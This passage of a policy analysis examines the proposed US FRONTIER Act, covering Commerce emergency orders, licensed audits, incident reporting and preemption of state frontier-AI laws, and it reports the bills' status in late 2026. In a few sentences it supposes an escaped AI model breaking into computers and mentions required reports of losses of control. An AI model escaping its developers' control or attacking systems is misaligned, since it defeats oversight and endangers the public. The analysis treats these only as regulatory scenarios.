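The most important uncertainty is the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition could include any such chance that exists today, even if nobody is planning an attack. Under that reading, the Secretary could suspend a model as soon as tests showed that it could give a novice serious help with a pathogen.

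A narrower reading would require the disaster itself to be imminent. The reference to emergency orders in the section's title supports this reading. But the Secretary would seldom know that somebody was about to use a model in an attack, so the power might be useless against the pathogen release. It would work better against an escaped model that was already breaking into computers.

### When Commerce would be the only route

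The bill would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency tried, the developer could ask a court to stop it.

In its commentary on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, LawAI, a group that studies AI law, reasonably objects to the government using powers that nobody designed for frontier AI, some of them legally questionable, without due process for the company. Under the Act, a developer subject to an order would at least know the evidence against it, how to get the order lifted and when the order would expire.

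The drawback is that the decision would depend on one official. A licensed auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act. The Secretary also would not need the agreement of the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have the technical responsibility. If the Secretary was too cautious or too close to the company, no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground.

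Other agencies could still act for other reasons. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could continue to investigate whether a company had misled consumers about its safeguards. But the bill also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer might object that catastrophe was the agency's real concern. An agency would probably be safer if it left the word "catastrophic" out of its stated reasons, even when it was worried about catastrophe.

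Below the threshold, neither the restriction on other agencies nor the Secretary's emergency power would apply. Suppose an escaped model could do at most $900 million of damage. The developer would have to report the escape, and other agencies could use any relevant powers they had, but Commerce could not suspend the model under this bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as letting officials see a lot but act only on large events.

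The reporting rules are much broader than California's. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and losses of control even if nobody had been hurt. The federal definition also covers a model's help in making a cyber weapon, which would include some cases the state laws miss, where criminals use AI advice but carry out the attack themselves.

The emergency power would not cover common wrong answers, however many deaths they caused, because such answers involve none of the pathways found in both the bill and the state laws.

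### Benefits that outweigh a catastrophe

Auditors would have to judge whether a very large developer had reduced the danger enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would be separate from the one for emergency orders, so a model could fail the audit without posing an imminent danger. The Secretary could also suspend a model whose benefits seemed greater than its risks, because the emergency power doesn't require weighing the two.

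Suppose a model brings society 50 billion dollars of benefits a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is 10 billion dollars a year, so the model passes easily. If a precaution costing 30 million dollars would halve the risk, it would save an expected 5 billion dollars a year, more than 160 times its cost, but the model would pass without it.

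An auditor could still recommend the precaution. But as a legal standard, the test allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, even when both developers could make their models safer at little cost. It would be better to also ask whether any further precaution was worth its cost, which is roughly how courts often think about negligence.

The test is also hard to apply when people disagree about the risk. If the chance of the same disaster could be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss ranges from 1 billion to 100 billion dollars. If the benefits were 50 billion dollars, one competent auditor could approve the model and another could reject it. Auditors would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer that pays them would have a strong incentive to overstate those benefits.

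The test adds together everyone's benefits and risks, so gains to some people could justify danger to others. Customers might value a model's help at 50 billion dollars, for example, while people who never used it bear the risk of a pandemic. A private auditor would be the first to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable. Governments make similar trade-offs when they approve roads or power stations, but usually through officials whom voters can remove.

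### From an executive order to the FRONTIER Act

President Trump began pressing for a single national AI standard before the House sponsors released their proposal. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal state laws. *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule. Jung argues that AI preemption will require a compromise between the parties.

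The White House followed with recommendations to Congress in March. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes them as more nuanced than blanket preemption, because they would override state laws that imposed "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, thought laws on companion chatbots would survive but the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois might not. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft,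 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Trahan and Obernolte then rewrote the draft as the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July. Trahan's office says the new version displaces state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address. The change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had criticised the draft.

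The July bill covers a narrower subject than the draft, but its section on state law has no expiry date. The draft's ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the states would then have regained their powers. Under the bill, they would have to persuade Congress to restore those powers.

### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. California could argue that its duties are not "new" because they predate the federal law, but a court that looked at the sponsors' purpose would probably reject that argument.

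States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies' use of it. California, for example, could keep its rules on companion chatbots for minors.

The clause on incident reporting is broader than this division suggests. It covers the reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples, such as the failure of a safety measure, don't all involve a catastrophe. A state might require developers to report any death that followed a wrong medical answer, as the EU does for some systems. A developer could then argue that the federal law had displaced this duty, even though the federal law would not require a report of the same death.

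No AI-specific law for adults would then entitle anyone to demand a report about the sixty overdoses. The state could answer that the clause is meant for frontier AI, as its heading indicates, and that the sponsors describe it as limited to catastrophic risk. It would be much safer for Congress to write that limit into the clause.

The restriction also protects more companies than the federal duties cover. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, including a small company whose medical model is far less capable than frontier models. Congress could therefore prevent a state from requiring incident reports from that company, even though federal law would not require any either.

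California might also have to stop enforcing its framework requirement months before the federal one began. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, but the section on state law has no starting date of its own and would presumably apply immediately. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that kept state duties in force until the federal duties replaced them.

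### A stronger law that states could not strengthen

For many catastrophic risks, the federal law would be tougher than the state laws it displaced. All large developers would need yearly audits, and the very large ones would also need the licensed auditors. The usual maximum fine would be a million dollars per violation per day, so one violation that lasted 25 days could cost as much as 25 separate violations in California.

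State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and enforce the federal rules. In a paper on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that having several enforcers of a single standard would keep Washington from being "a single point of failure". This is an advantage over leaving enforcement to the Justice Department alone, but states still could not change a federal rule that proved too weak.

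The bill would also let Commerce raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers have duties. Commerce is supposed to set the thresholds so that they cover everyone who presents a catastrophic risk. If a cheaper model that used less computing power became dangerous, only Congress could extend the duties to its developer, because Commerce could not lower the thresholds and California could not require the developer to publish a safety framework.

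Supporters of a *federal floor* want states to be able to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent testing, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. ARI also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

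The main argument for a *ceiling*, which states may not exceed, is that companies should not face fifty different rules. This argument is weak for catastrophic risk, because the three existing state laws are almost identical. State rules on hiring, insurance and other uses of AI differ much more, but the FRONTIER Act mostly does not affect them. Companies could obey several safety laws at once by meeting the strictest one, though uniformity may matter more later if states start to demand conflicting tests or safeguards.

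A better reason for federal control is that a catastrophe can cross state borders and may involve secret intelligence that a state doesn't have. But harm from wrong answers can cross state borders too. If one dosage error kills sixty people across thirty states, each state may have only two deaths, and its attorney general may not notice the pattern. The size of the worst possible incident therefore doesn't reliably show whether the federal government or the states should handle it.

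### A consumer case about a catastrophe

One event can be both a catastrophe and a consumer protection case, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. Suppose a developer advertises that its model will never help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests have shown that the safeguards often fail. A man then uses the model in a pathogen release that kills 200 people. The state attorney general sues for false advertising, and some of the families sue for negligence.

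| What the state or the families want | Would the FRONTIER Act prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A penalty for false advertising | Probably not |
| Compensation for negligence | Probably not, but the developer has an argument |
| An order to publish future risk tests | Probably |
| An order to stop offering the model in the state | Unclear |
| A fine under SB 53 for not reporting the incident | Yes, if the bill displaces SB 53 as its sponsors intend |

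The bill's protection for general laws seems to cover the false advertising claim, because a ban on false advertising applies to every business, not just AI developers. The developer would point to the bill's separate protection for consumer laws about the use of AI, which applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on how developers build, test or release models. But the protection for general laws has no such condition, and the company could comply with the ban without testing anything, by no longer making the false statement.

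A negligence claim is harder, since the families would have to argue that the developer should have tested or protected its model better. The developer would call that a state requirement about testing, and could cite a 2008 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injury lawsuits. But the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves general laws, and negligence law is among the most general.

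Even a clause expressly preserving lawsuits might not guarantee that they can proceed. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, although the federal statute preserved ordinary lawsuits, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. A developer whose licensed auditor had approved its safeguards could make a similar argument. The families of people who died could reply that Congress wanted adequate safeguards and did not promise developers any particular choice of them. The families would probably have the better argument, but they might spend years litigating the federal question before a jury heard their case.

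The order to publish tests would come much closer to an obligation the bill forbids, because it concerns a developer's disclosure about catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the bill forbids an order to stop offering the model. The rule that makes Commerce's emergency orders exclusive binds federal officials, not state courts. But a state judge who suspended the model until its developer improved its tests would in effect be regulating how the model is evaluated and released.

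Congress could avoid much of this litigation by stating that the Act does not affect claims for compensation or claims over false statements, even when they concern a catastrophe. The families could then sue without first having to show that their case was about something less than a catastrophe. Congress could still let only the federal government issue orders about future audits and risk reports.

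### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law, and their sponsors have not settled on one version.

| Proposal | Approach to state law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Three-year ban on state rules about model development | Draft from June; its sponsors rewrote the frontier rules |
| FRONTIER Act | No state duties in three areas, with no expiry date | Introduced in July; updated summary in November |
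| Senate draft | Override of state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on the bill's final text | Outline in November |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Several other AI bills had moved faster, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new text could change any of the July provisions, including the broad incident-reporting clause.

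On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a bipartisan safety bill. An outline can show what its sponsors want, but disputes about preemption often depend on a few words, such as "new" or "in substantial part", that only a full text contains.

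The Senate draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It would have given AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, a duty of care could cover harm from a wrong dose as well as from a pathogen. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so how much it helped someone with a smaller injury would depend on whether the federal duty replaced the state protections they lost.

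Senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of September, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Very little time remains to pass a bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the new Congress. The state laws will apply in the meantime.
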